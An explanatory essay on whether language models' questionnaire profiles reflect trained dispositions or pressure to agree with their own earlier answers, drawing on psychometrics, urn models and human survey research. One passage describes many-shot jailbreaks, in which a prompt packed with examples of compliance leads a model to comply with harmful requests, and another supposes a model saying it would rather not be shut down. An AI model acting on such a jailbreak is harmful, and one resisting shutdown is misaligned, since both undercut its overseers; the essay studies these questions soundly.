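# Does a language model's character look coherent because it agrees with its own earlier answers?

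## Multi-question tests of a model's character and the question they raise

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Researchers now routinely give these models questionnaires that psychologists developed for people, from personality inventories to surveys of moral and political opinion. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, which borrows its methods from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Researchers usually summarize the answers as a profile, which might describe a model as agreeable or averse to risk. The answers often fit together well enough that the profile seems to describe something real.

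In an invented example, a researcher asks a chat model whether it is all right to tell a friend you love a present that you dislike. The model answers No. In the same conversation, the researcher asks whether a doctor may soften a bad prognosis to keep a patient hopeful, and then whether a manager may hide coming layoffs to protect morale. The model answers No both times. A reader of the transcript would conclude that the model puts honesty above comfort.

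That transcript could have come about in two ways. Training may have given the model a disposition, meaning a tendency to answer or act in a certain way that shows up in a new conversation, without help from earlier answers. Or the first No may have been close to random, and the other two followed because the model wrote them with that No in its context. This second explanation is self-consistency pressure, meaning the influence of a model's earlier answers in a conversation on its later ones. Both could be at work, and the only way to separate them is to change the conversation.

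| What the researcher changes | If a disposition produced the answers | If self-consistency pressure produced them |
|---|---|---|
| Asks each question in its own conversation | The answers still match | The answers match less often |
| Replaces the first No with a Yes | The later answers stay at No | The later answers move toward Yes |
| Asks about the layoffs first | The answers stay the same | Whichever answer comes first sets the line for the rest |

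Self-consistency pressure differs from sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers toward the views of the person it is talking to. If the researcher in the example had begun by praising honesty, the three Nos might be flattery, but the researcher gave no opinion. The pressure is also unrelated to the engineering method called "self-consistency", in which an engineer samples many solutions to one problem and takes a majority vote. Those samples have no access to one another, whereas self-consistency pressure exists only because each answer comes after others in the same text.

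### What depends on the answer

Developers publish documents describing the values they intend their models to have, and train the models toward those values. Questionnaire profiles then serve as a check on the result. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, note that such profiles are also used in safety assessments of how likely a model is to make risky or harmful choices. If a tester collects twenty answers against deception in one conversation, and the last nineteen followed from the first, the tester has closer to one piece of evidence than twenty. That evidence is also a poor guide to how the model will behave in a conversation that starts differently, such as one where it has already told a lie.

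Arguments about model welfare, that is, about whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, face the same difficulty. Suppose a model answers that it would rather not be shut down and then gives a dozen further answers in keeping with that. It looks like a settled preference. If the preference vanishes whenever the conversation opens with a different question, there is much less for a welfare argument to work with. (A preference that survived would still not show that the model feels anything. Ye and colleagues treat constructs such as personality, when applied to models, as patterns in their output, and make no claim about subjective experience.)

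### What a model has in front of it when it answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ye and colleagues give the standard formula:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The left side is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. On the right, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training fixed. The preceding tokens usually include both the user's questions and whatever the model has already written. So a No on the layoffs question can come from θ, from the two earlier Nos, or from both. (How strongly a model follows its earlier text is itself something θ determines, which is one reason the two explanations are hard to untangle.)

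A model's context is the text available to it when it writes its next words. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares context to working memory in its *Glossary* and contrasts it with the far larger body of text used in training. The model does not keep this memory between answers. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface programmers use to reach Claude is stateless by default, so their software sends the full conversation history with every request. When the researcher asks about layoffs, the software sends the first two questions and both Nos again, and the model processes all of it before answering.

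A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone builds a way for it to do so. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude keep files between sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, starts each session afresh but can carry over knowledge through the user's instructions and notes that Claude wrote earlier. With these features switched off, a new conversation contains none of the earlier questions or answers. A psychologist cannot erase earlier questions from a human respondent's memory in this way, so the person remembers the first question while answering the second.

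An experimenter can also change the model's earlier answers. Anthropic tells programmers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's. An inserted answer is one that the experimenter writes into the transcript as if the model had given it. On Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation, the interface rejects a "prefill", which is text that starts the model's current answer. Experimenters can still edit complete earlier answers, which are the ones that matter here.

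An order effect is a change in answers caused by changing the order of the questions. Coupling is narrower and measures how far the answer to one question shifts when the earlier answer to a different question is switched from No to Yes.

### An early version of the question

Researchers were asking a similar question when GPT-3.5 was current. In one early study, posted on a research forum, they first told the model that people thought it was a good idea to unplug it, and asked whether it supported this. The model answered Yes, but after writing a first-person poem full of fear and uncertainty, it answered No to the same question.

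The study then did this at scale with 16 short pieces of writing (poems, stories, satire and opinion pieces). It put each one before a test question and compared the answer with the one the model gave when the question stood alone. Five models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series answered questions on nine subjects, in about 32,000 dialogues. Many of the pieces hardly changed the average answer, but others did, sometimes in unexpected directions. On questions about deontology, the view that duties and rules make acts right or wrong, first-person stories made an older model agree less, while every type of writing made GPT-3.5 agree more. On questions about conscientiousness, answers varied less between contexts in the models with more fine-tuning, which is roughly what one would expect if training were instilling a disposition.

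These models and their results are long out of date. The study also measured only sensitivity to context in general, because it used pieces such as poems rather than questionnaire answers, and GPT-3.5 had written the 16 pieces for all five models. It did not test whether earlier answers on a related subject lead a model to give later answers that agree with them. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) came closer by giving models the same personality test in two ways, with each question asked separately and as one continuous conversation.

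### Rating scales and reverse-keyed items

Most personality tests use a rating scale instead of the Yes or No answers in the invented example. Each question or statement in a questionnaire is an item, and one complete pass of a model through the questionnaire is a run. In the test that Sandhan and colleagues used, each item is a short statement about the model, such as "You love to daydream", and the model picks one of five options, from "Very Accurate" (5 points) to "Very Inaccurate" (1 point). Each item belongs to one of the Big Five, the traits most personality research uses: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model's score on a trait is the average of its scores on that trait's items.

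Some items on a personality test are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. On an openness scale, for example, daydreaming counts toward the trait, but "Do not like poetry" counts against it and is scored from 1 for "Very Accurate" to 5 for "Very Inaccurate". Without reverse-keyed items, a high score could reflect either the trait or a habit of agreeing.

Meyer and colleagues show how to separate a trait from a bias toward agreeing. Suppose a model gives an average raw rating of 4 out of 5 to neuroticism items such as "I worry about things", and also 4 to reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool". To estimate the trait, they add half the difference between the averages to the scale's midpoint of 3, which gives 3. To estimate the bias, they subtract the midpoint from half the sum, which gives 1. If the questionnaire had included only the worry items, the model would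 have seemed anxious.

Bias of this kind is common. When Meyer and colleagues ran a 300-item Big Five inventory on 56 models, it accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent among humans. They asked every item in a fresh context, so pressure to agree with earlier answers cannot be the cause. A lean toward one end of the scale is a disposition in the minimal sense that it appears without earlier answers, but it is not anxiety, openness, or any other trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure. Using separate conversations therefore rules out self-consistency as the source of apparent coherence, but does not rule out this bias.

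### Temperature and log-odds

A model's output at each step is a set of probabilities, and software then draws a token from them. Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 a model that gives Yes a probability of 70 percent will answer Yes in about 70 runs out of 100. Lower settings favour the likelier answer, and at zero the software simply takes the most probable token, so a lean of 51 to 49 can come out as the same answer every time. (Almost every time: Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at zero.)

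Consistent scores across repeated runs can therefore have more than one explanation. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) describes 100 runs per model at the minimum temperature, with the items in random order and in batches of ten. Consistent scores at that temperature could reflect a strong disposition, or a weak tendency that shows up in nearly every run because the temperature is so low. Researchers cannot always vary the temperature to check which, because Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Items within a batch also share a context, so a model's earlier answers may have made its later ones more consistent.

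When the probabilities are available, log-odds give a finer measure than counts of answers. The log-odds of Yes are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of Yes. They are 0 when p is 50 percent, positive above that and negative below. The same change in probability moves the log-odds more when p is near 0 or 100 percent. Going from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.70, while going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41. Coupling can be measured as the change in log-odds when the earlier answer is changed. If the model says Yes to the layoffs question with probability 0.30 after an earlier No, and 0.70 after an inserted Yes, the log-odds go from −0.85 to +0.85 and the coupling is about 1.69.

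### Cronbach's alpha, and who counts as a respondent

To say how well a questionnaire's items hang together, psychologists usually report Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, which Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, sets out, it needs only the number of items k and the mean correlation between pairs of items, r̄:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Alkhadim's example is a three-item scale about wanting to outdo other students. The mean correlation between items is 0.749, so alpha is 2.247 / 2.498, or 0.899. Some of that comes from near-duplicate wording, and correcting for overlap in meaning lowers alpha to 0.793.

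Alpha also rises with the number of items, even if they are no more closely related. With a mean correlation of 0.2 between items, ten items give an alpha of 0.71 and sixty give 0.94. Alpha assumes that answers do not influence one another, which test theorists call local independence. Self-consistency pressure violates this assumption, and *Do the Redundant and Locally Dependent Items of the LS/CMI Contribute*, a study of a questionnaire for predicting reoffending, explains that such violations inflate alpha.

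When only one language model is tested, it is also unclear who the respondents are. A positive correlation between two items means that, across many respondents, those who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, stress that alpha is a property of the scores from a particular sample, not of the test. If all respondents answer identically, there is no variation and alpha is undefined.

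One solution is to assign personas. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes prompts that surround each item with varying biographical descriptions and instructions, so that one model yields many simulated respondents. This provides the variation needed to calculate alpha, but the variation comes from the personas. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines one item, about disliking change, across 31 models, using personas based on 30 real people and 20 independent draws for each persona. Repeated draws for the same persona had a standard deviation of only 0.21 points on average, so nearly all the spread between simulated respondents came from the persona descriptions. The real people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. In Gemini 3 Flash, which had the widest spread, the answers correlated strongly with a single field of the description (−0.94) but hardly at all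 with the real people's answers (−0.10).

A high alpha from such a sample mostly shows that the model plays its roles coherently, perhaps too coherently. When items correlate more strongly with each other than they do in people, but each item varies less, the profiles may be stereotyped (*From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, 2026).

The other solution is to treat repeated runs of the same model as the respondents, but alpha can then mislead badly. If a model has a very firm disposition, its runs barely differ, and the remaining differences are due to chance and unrelated from one item to the next, so alpha is near zero. Alpha approaches 1, however, for a model that has no settled view but picks its first answer at random and makes all its later answers follow it. Some of its runs are Yes throughout and others are No throughout, so the items correlate almost perfectly across runs.

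## How agreement with earlier answers can look like a trait

A model that picks its first answer at random and then always follows it is an extreme case, but much weaker copying also raises alpha. To calculate by how much, we need an explicit rule for how one answer affects the next.

### A rule for copying

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, formalizes a very simple rule. A model answers question A and then question B. With probability r its second answer repeats the first, and otherwise it answers B as if nothing had come before:

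P(second answer is b | first answer was a) = r · [b = a] + (1 − r) · p_B(b)

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and p_B(b) is the probability of answer b when B comes first. When r = 0 the model does no copying, and as r approaches 1 the content of question B stops affecting the answer.

Suppose a model says Yes to A 80 percent of the time and to B 40 percent of the time when each is asked first, and r, the chance that it copies its earlier answer, is 0.5. When B is asked second, its Yes rate is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40, or 60 percent. B's rate has moved 20 points toward A's, which is r times the 40-point gap. But if both questions get a Yes 50 percent of the time when asked first, there is no gap, and the Yes rates stay the same however strong the copying is. A researcher who swapped the order and compared the Yes rates would find no difference, because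 the copying affects only which answers occur together.

Kang also lets the copying rate differ after Yes and after No. Suppose a model copies an earlier Yes with probability 0.8 and an earlier No with probability 0.2, and otherwise answers the new question independently. If it is asked two 50/50 questions in a row, it will answer Yes to the second 65 percent of the time. That would look like a habit of agreeing, although the model answers Yes only half the time when asked either question alone.

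Kang uses the rule to study a regularity in human surveys (the QQ equality), and notes that Wang and colleagues earlier tested a "repeat-choice" model on human data. Their version predicts that order effects grow in proportion to the gap between the two questions, as in the example above. They found a correlation of 0.04, so that version describes people badly. It may or may not describe language models better, but it is simple enough to show how copying would affect a whole questionnaire.

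### Ten items with no opinions behind them

In an invented example, a questionnaire has ten Yes-or-No items. When each item is asked in a fresh context, the model answers Yes half the time, and its answers to different items are unrelated. A researcher puts all ten items into one conversation, repeats the run many times, and calculates alpha, treating each run as a respondent. If each item were asked in a fresh context instead, alpha would be zero.

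Suppose first that each answer copies the one just before it, so that neighbouring items correlate at r = 0.5. An item affects the one two places later only through the item between them, so items two apart correlate at 0.25, items three apart at 0.125, and so on. Ten items make 45 pairs, with nine pairs of neighbours, eight pairs two apart, and so on down to one pair nine apart. The correlations add up to 9 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 + … + 1 × 0.002, which is about 8.00, so the average is 8.00 / 45, or 0.178. The formula for alpha then gives 1.78 / 2.60, or 0.68.

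A model might instead follow the balance of everything it has answered so far. The standard mathematical model for this is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one Yes ball and one No ball. For each item, someone draws a ball at random, records it as the answer, and puts it back together with a new ball of the same kind. After n answers, k of them Yes, the probability that the next answer is Yes is

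(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is 1/2 for the first item, 2/3 after one Yes, and 3/4 after two.

The first two answers are both Yes with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If they were independent, that probability would be 1/4. Dividing the difference, 1/12, by the variance of a 50/50 answer, 1/4, gives a correlation of 1/3. Every other pair of answers has the same correlation, even the first and last. Alpha is therefore 3.33 / 4, or 0.83.

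An urn also produces some runs that look like evidence of a strong opinion. Every total from zero to ten Yes answers is equally likely, so one run in 11 is all Yes and another one in 11 is all No. Ten independent coin flips would give all Yes once in 1,024 tries. In the earlier example about the unwanted present, the prognosis and the layoffs, an urn would give three Nos with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one time in four. So a single transcript like that is weak evidence that the model has any view about honesty.

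### Copying a word and copying a stance

Now suppose that five of the ten items are reverse-keyed. The effect on alpha depends on what the urn counts. If it counts stances, a model that has said Yes to "I enjoy poetry" will lean toward No on "I find poetry dull". The two answers agree after scoring, and alpha is still 0.83.

If the model tallies the word "Yes", it leans toward Yes on both regular and reverse-keyed items. Reverse-scoring then changes the correlation between a regular item and a reverse-keyed one from +1/3 to −1/3. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 are keyed in the same direction and 25 in opposite directions. The average correlation is (20 − 25) / 45 × 1/3, or −0.037, and alpha is −0.37 / 0.667, or about −0.56. A negative alpha means that the item scores tend to cancel out when added up.

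| How the model answers | Average correlation between items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Each item in a fresh context | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the previous answer half the time | 0.178 | 0.68 |
| Follows the running tally (urn) | 0.333 | 0.83 |
| Follows the running tally of the words "Yes" and "No", with five items reverse-keyed | −0.037 | −0.56 |

If the model copies only the previous answer, the position of the reverse-keyed items also affects alpha. With word copying at r = 0.5, alpha drops to −1.83 when regular and reverse-keyed items alternate. It is +0.51 when five regular items are followed by five reverse-keyed ones, because most adjacent items are keyed the same way. Alpha could therefore fail to reveal much of the word copying in a questionnaire that groups its reverse-keyed items at the end.

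A negative alpha can also arise without copying. If each run began with its own fixed leaning toward Yes or No, and no answer affected any other, alpha would be exactly the same −0.56. The bias toward agreeing that Meyer and colleagues found is a leaning of this sort. A good alpha on a balanced questionnaire rules out only the cruder kind of copying, in which the model repeats the same Yes or No, because a model that can interpret a reverse-keyed item can still copy the stance of its earlier answers.

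### Two explanations with identical statistics

The urn and the fixed leanings give the same alpha because of Bruno de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, in which order makes no difference to probability. The urn's answers are exchangeable. For example, the probability of Yes, Yes, No is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of No, Yes, Yes is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12.

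According to de Finetti's theorem, any such sequence that could go on indefinitely has the same statistics as one generated in two steps. First, a hidden number p is drawn at random for the run. Then each answer is independently Yes with probability p. For the urn in the example, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The average of p²(1 − p) over those values is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12 again.

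In the two-step version, no answer influences any other. One run happens to start with p at 0.9 and says Yes nearly every time, while another starts at 0.2 and mostly says No. An early Yes predicts a later Yes only because it is a sign of a high p, whereas in the urn the early Yes helps cause the later one.

*Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2023) applies this result to an old dispute about whether some people succeed repeatedly because early success brings more success, as in the urn, or because they had more talent from the start. Both explanations assign the same probability to every possible career, so no statistical test can separate them, even with records from more people. Likewise, a researcher who has only questionnaire transcripts and knows nothing about how they arose can't tell the urn from a hidden trait, whether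 there are ten transcripts or a thousand.

The same problem arises with answers other than Yes and No. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that every model with a hidden talent has an equivalent model without one, in which each result depends only on earlier results and luck. One of their examples can be applied to rating scales. Suppose each run has its own trait level, and each rating is that level plus random noise, with both normally distributed. The equivalent model has no trait level and draws each new rating around a weighted average of a starting value and all the ratings so far. If trait levels vary between runs as much as the noise varies within them, and the starting value is 3, then after ratings of 5 and 4 the next rating centres on (3 + 5 + 4) / 3, or 4.

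A fixed hidden trait can produce the same pattern of answers as copying only if the answers are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. They aren't exchangeable when the model copies only its previous answer, because neighbouring items then correlate more than distant ones. A researcher could check for this by shuffling the questionnaire. But this pattern rules out only a trait whose effect stays the same throughout the run. Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that a trait whose effect can change from item to item, like a mood that drifts during the run, can produce the same pattern of answers as any copying process.

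A wrong model can also fit the data well. In the MusicLab experiments, participants in nine groups listened to 48 unfamiliar rock songs and downloaded the ones they liked. In eight groups, people could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. In the ninth they couldn't, so earlier downloads could not influence later ones. Gelastopoulos and colleagues fitted an urn model, which assumes that influence, to the ninth group's downloads. It matched them very well, and the researchers knew it was wrong only because they knew how the experiment worked.

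Their solution is to experiment, for instance by studying people who received an early success at random. This is easy with a language model, because the researcher can insert an answer. Under either explanation, when the model answers the first two items of the ten-item example naturally, it follows a first Yes with a second Yes with probability 2/3. The researcher then replaces the first answer with a Yes or No chosen by coin flip. If the urn explanation is right, the second answer is Yes with probability 2/3 after an inserted Yes and 1/3 after an inserted No, a coupling of 1.39. If each run has a hidden p, the coin flip doesn't affect it, so the second answer is Yes with probability 1/2 either way and the coupling is zero.

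Coupling also depends on how many other answers are in the context. At the tenth item of an urn run, switching one of the nine earlier answers might move the probability of Yes only from 5/11 to 6/11, a coupling of 0.36. Together, the earlier answers still influence the next one as strongly as before, but each contributes less. An experimenter who changes a single answer late in a long questionnaire could therefore easily underestimate their combined influence.

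### Runs that start from the same prompt

It is natural to assume a hidden p for human respondents, because people differ before they read the first question. It is much harder to see how separate runs of one language model could differ in that way if they all begin with the same prompt. The parameters and the text are the same, so the probabilities for the first answer should be the same too.

Answers drawn separately from the same context are very nearly independent of one another. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the calculation that turns a context into probabilities is repeatable, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests computes the same result. Variation comes mostly from the random draw of tokens afterwards. Some also comes from the way servers process requests from many users in batches, because the size of the batch can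 change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order slightly affects the total. When the company added the same eight numbers in random orders, it got 102 different totals. Such small differences could change the outcome when two tokens are nearly tied, but it is hard to see why they would push ten answers in the same direction.

If runs from an identical prompt split into a mostly-Yes group and a mostly-No group, the split almost certainly came from text the model sampled along the way. Drawing that conclusion requires both the transcripts and knowledge of how the model works, which psychologists don't have for people. A test can also use the spread of totals across runs, because urn totals have four times the variance of totals from ten independent 50/50 answers.

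The argument works only if the prompts are identical. If the researcher gives each run a different persona, or compares different models, each respondent can have its own p from the beginning and the ambiguity returns. Sampled text also includes any reasoning the model writes before its first answer. If the model writes there that honesty matters most and then answers all ten items accordingly, the answers agree because of that sentence, not because of one another. If every run comes out the same way, there is no split to explain. The model may have a firm disposition, or the first item may have a lopsided answer that the others follow, and the researcher can tell which only by asking the items in fresh contexts.

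### Inferring a character from the transcript

One possible explanation for why a language model's earlier answers would affect its later ones is that the model sticks to a position because the position is its own, much as a person might after committing to one. A rival explanation is that the model uses the transcript as evidence of what kind of character is speaking, then writes what that character would probably say next.

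Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds set out an early version of this account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They focus on base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. Given the opening of a dialogue, such a model continues it in the same vein, so a chatbot built on one is in effect playing a part. They compare the chatbot to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a scripted character in advance, because it begins with a range of possible characters and narrows that range as the conversation goes on.

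Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and stick to it, but according to Shanahan and colleagues, the chatbot never picks one. It makes up each answer on the spot to fit the ones it has already given, and each answer rules out more objects. If it has said that the object isn't alive, fits in a pocket and is made of metal, the object could still be a key, a coin or a paper clip.

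When the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits everything it has said. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. That could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues add that the shortcoming is easy to fix, for example by having the chatbot record its object in a hidden note. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on secret choices like this.

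"Role play with large language models" compares a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. On this view, the conversation so far is always compatible with many characters, and the model has not settled on one. It might therefore give twenty consistent answers about honesty without having a settled character, just as it might give twenty answers that fit a paper clip without having chosen a paper clip at the start.

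Twenty questions is an especially favourable case, though, because the prompt doesn't favour a paper clip over a key, whereas developers train their models to favour honesty. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, extends the account to models with this further training, or post-training. In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters from the text it first trains on, and post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example works as evidence about the Assistant. Versions of the Assistant that would give the reply in the example become more likely, and other versions less likely.

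Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and earlier conversation narrows that range further. *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character across contexts. It gives the example of many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. A model that would normally refuse then complies, because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

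Some invented numbers show how inferring the Assistant's character from its earlier answers could produce self-consistency pressure. Suppose only two Assistants are possible, and they are equally likely at first. The strict one answers No to 90 percent of questions about whether it is all right to shade the truth, and the lenient one answers No to 30 percent. The probability that the first answer is No is then 0.60. That No raises the probability of the strict Assistant to 0.75, so the probability of a second No is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. After two Nos, the probability of a third is 0.84. If the experimenter instead inserts a Yes as the first answer, the probability that the second is No drops to 0.375. The coupling, which is the difference between the log-odds of a No after a No and after a Yes, is 1.61.

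Suppose that training has made the strict Assistant 99 percent likely from the start. The second answer is then No with probability 0.90 after a No and 0.86 after an inserted Yes, and the coupling falls to 0.36. On this account, the model makes the same kind of inference whether it shows a disposition or self-consistency pressure, so the two are not really rival mechanisms. How much its earlier answers matter depends on how much uncertainty training has left about the Assistant's character.

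The urn also fits this account. Suppose an observer doesn't know a speaker's p and considers every value equally likely. After hearing k Yes answers out of n, the observer should expect another Yes with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2), which is exactly the urn's rule. So if an inserted answer shifts later answers, that is evidence against a trait fixed before the run began, but it can't show whether the model is sticking to a position or inferring a character.

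Character inference doesn't always produce agreement. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its reasoning that this was correct but began its answer with "No" before correcting itself. They suggest that the model has learned two conflicting things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it tends to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions like this. Their explanation is a guess, and it is hard to use examples to refute an account that fits both agreement and contradiction. But the case shows that a strong habit can override a model's earlier text, even when that text is only a few words back.

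### Why authorship should matter less

If a model agrees with earlier answers because it is committed to its own positions, answers written by anyone else should influence it much less. If it is inferring a character, an answer's influence should depend on how much it reveals about that character, whoever wrote it. Suppose the user reports that this same assistant has said No to every such question today. The model has given no such answers in the conversation, so it has little to be committed to. But the report could be nearly as good evidence about the character as the answers themselves.

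Comparing a "No" the model wrote with an identical "No" the experimenter inserted can't show whether it matters who wrote the answer, because the two contexts are the same and so are the probabilities for what comes next. Authorship can make a difference only if something in the text reflects it, such as a speaker label or a recognizable style.

Style is a complication, because models can recognize text that resembles their own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of news articles and later asked it whether it had written them. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had, and close to zero for summaries written by people. For summaries it had written while playing other characters, the probability ranged from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate.

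G. interprets this as inference, in which the model weighs how likely different characters would have been to write the text. The evidence is correlational, and G. did not identify the mechanism inside the network. The librarian's high score also suggests that the model detects voice rather than authorship. Still, if a model detects that a passage doesn't sound like the Assistant, it may give that passage less weight as evidence about the Assistant. A long inserted answer in someone else's style might then have less influence than the model's own answer, even if the model has no commitment to what it said earlier. An inserted "Yes" or "No" largely avoids this problem because one word has hardly any style.

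## What research on human questionnaires found

People's answers to a question also depend on what came before it. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton, then president, and Al Gore, the vice president, were honest and trustworthy. Half of the respondents heard the question about Clinton first, and the other half heard the one about Gore first. Kang gives the share who said yes:

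| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

When respondents were asked about either man second, his rating moved toward the other's, and the gap between the two shrank from 18 points to 3. Gallup changed only the order of the questions, so the difference can be attributed to that order.

The copying rule described earlier roughly fits these numbers. Clinton's rating rose 7 points and Gore's fell 8, so each moved about 42 percent of the way across the 18-point gap, as expected if people repeated their first answer 42 percent of the time. But if their answers had otherwise been independent, about 29 percent of people would have trusted one man and not the other. The actual figure was about 22 percent in both orders (this match is an example of the QQ equality mentioned earlier). Many people had presumably formed opinions of both men before Gallup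 called, so the poll shows an order effect on top of those opinions.

Asking one question before another does not always bring the answers closer together. Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, describes additive effects, in which each of two items is rated higher when it is asked second, and subtractive effects, in which each is rated lower.

### Whether answering makes people more consistent

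A personality questionnaire asks dozens of related questions, so earlier answers have many chances to influence later ones. Eric Knowles tested this in *Item Context Effects on Personality Scales* (1988) by making many versions of a questionnaire, so that every item appeared in every position and later items would not fit the rest better just because they were better items. According to Şahin (2021), in *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties*, Knowles found that position made no difference to the average score, but that items became more reliable toward the end, meaning that they predicted a person's total score better. Knowles concluded that each answer leaves a "residue" that makes the following items more reliable.

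Copying is not the only possible explanation for the remaining effect. In the urn model, every answer correlates equally strongly with the total, regardless of its position, and the same is true of a fixed trait with a constant amount of noise. The correlation therefore rises only if something changes as people answer. They might copy more once they realize what the questions are about, or they might get better at describing a trait they had all along.

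Hamilton and Shuminsky ran a similar experiment in 1990 and also found a rise. Sparks, Cary and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Role of Item Sequencing of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire‐15*, note that the rise was stronger when participants were less focused. Hamilton and Shuminsky explained that questions about yourself make you more self-aware. If so, distracted people have the most room to improve, and their later answers fit together better because those answers are more accurate.

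Later studies only modestly support the rise in reliability. *Is reliability compromised towards the end of long personality inventories?* (2019) describes 2,352 volunteers who each answered about 500 items in their own random order. People answered the second half faster, but their ratings there were, if anything, more reliable than in the first half. Ratings from both halves predicted reports of everyday behaviour about equally well, so there is no sign that people had stopped reading and begun to copy their earlier answers. In *A proposed method to investigate reliability throughout a questionnaire*, Wentzel-Larsen, Norekvål and colleagues (2011) studied 632 heart patients who completed a 60-item coping questionnaire. Estimated reliability rose across the items about optimism and fell across a group that included avoiding people. But every patient saw the items in the same order, so the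 items' content could explain both trends.

If people copy their earlier answers, their answers to neighbouring items should also match more closely than those to distant ones. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2009), in *The proximity effect*, found this among 3,114 people, but only for items keyed in the same direction. When one item was reverse-keyed, the two answers were less consistent if the items were close. Someone trying to look consistent would surely take most care when opposite items are side by side. Weijters and colleagues suggest instead that people reuse the same thoughts for a similar item nearby, and look for new ones when a nearby item asks the opposite. Gehlbach and Barge (2012), in *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses*, offer a related explanation based on three experiments, in which people often used their first answer as a starting point for the next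 and adjusted too little from it.

*Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* (2021) reports two failed attempts to replicate such effects, with 742 and 205 respondents, mostly students, who answered personality inventories in random order. The researchers expected correlations to be strong between neighbouring items and to fade quickly with distance, but they found no such pattern.

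*The Item Context Effect* reports four experiments with 4,895 people. Participants first answered items keyed in the same direction, items keyed in the opposite direction, filler items, or, in the control group, nothing. They then answered two short personality questionnaires. Scores and correlations between items hardly differed between groups, although a stricter statistical test did not confirm that the questionnaires worked the same way in every group.

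On balance, earlier answers seem to have little influence on later ones in ordinary personality questionnaires, at least when the questionnaires mix items about different traits. This is not very surprising, because adults describing their own personality can draw on decades of experience as well as their last few answers.

### Answers that create their own correlations

Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, argued that asking people about something they have never considered can create the opinions a survey is supposed to measure. Someone with no ready answer has to construct one, and will use their answer to an earlier question if it comes easily to mind and seems more relevant than anything else they can easily recall.

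Suppose an interviewer asks a man who has never thought about electric cars whether they are good for the environment, whether he likes them, and whether he will buy one. He says yes to the first question and bases each later answer on the one before. If many respondents do the same, beliefs about the environment will predict liking, and liking will predict the intention to buy, even though the respondents had no such chain of opinions before the interview. Feldman and Lynch called this self-generated validity. Their theory implies that earlier answers should influence later ones least when people already have a firm opinion that they can easily recall.

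The effect can extend beyond the survey to what people later buy. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) tested this in three large field studies of consumers in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* They used data from surveyed consumers to estimate what both surveyed and unsurveyed consumers had intended to buy before any survey, then compared these estimates with actual purchases. The correlation between the two was on average 58 percent higher among surveyed consumers. For example, a correlation of 0.30 among unsurveyed consumers would correspond to about 0.47 among surveyed ones.

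### Hiding the earlier answers

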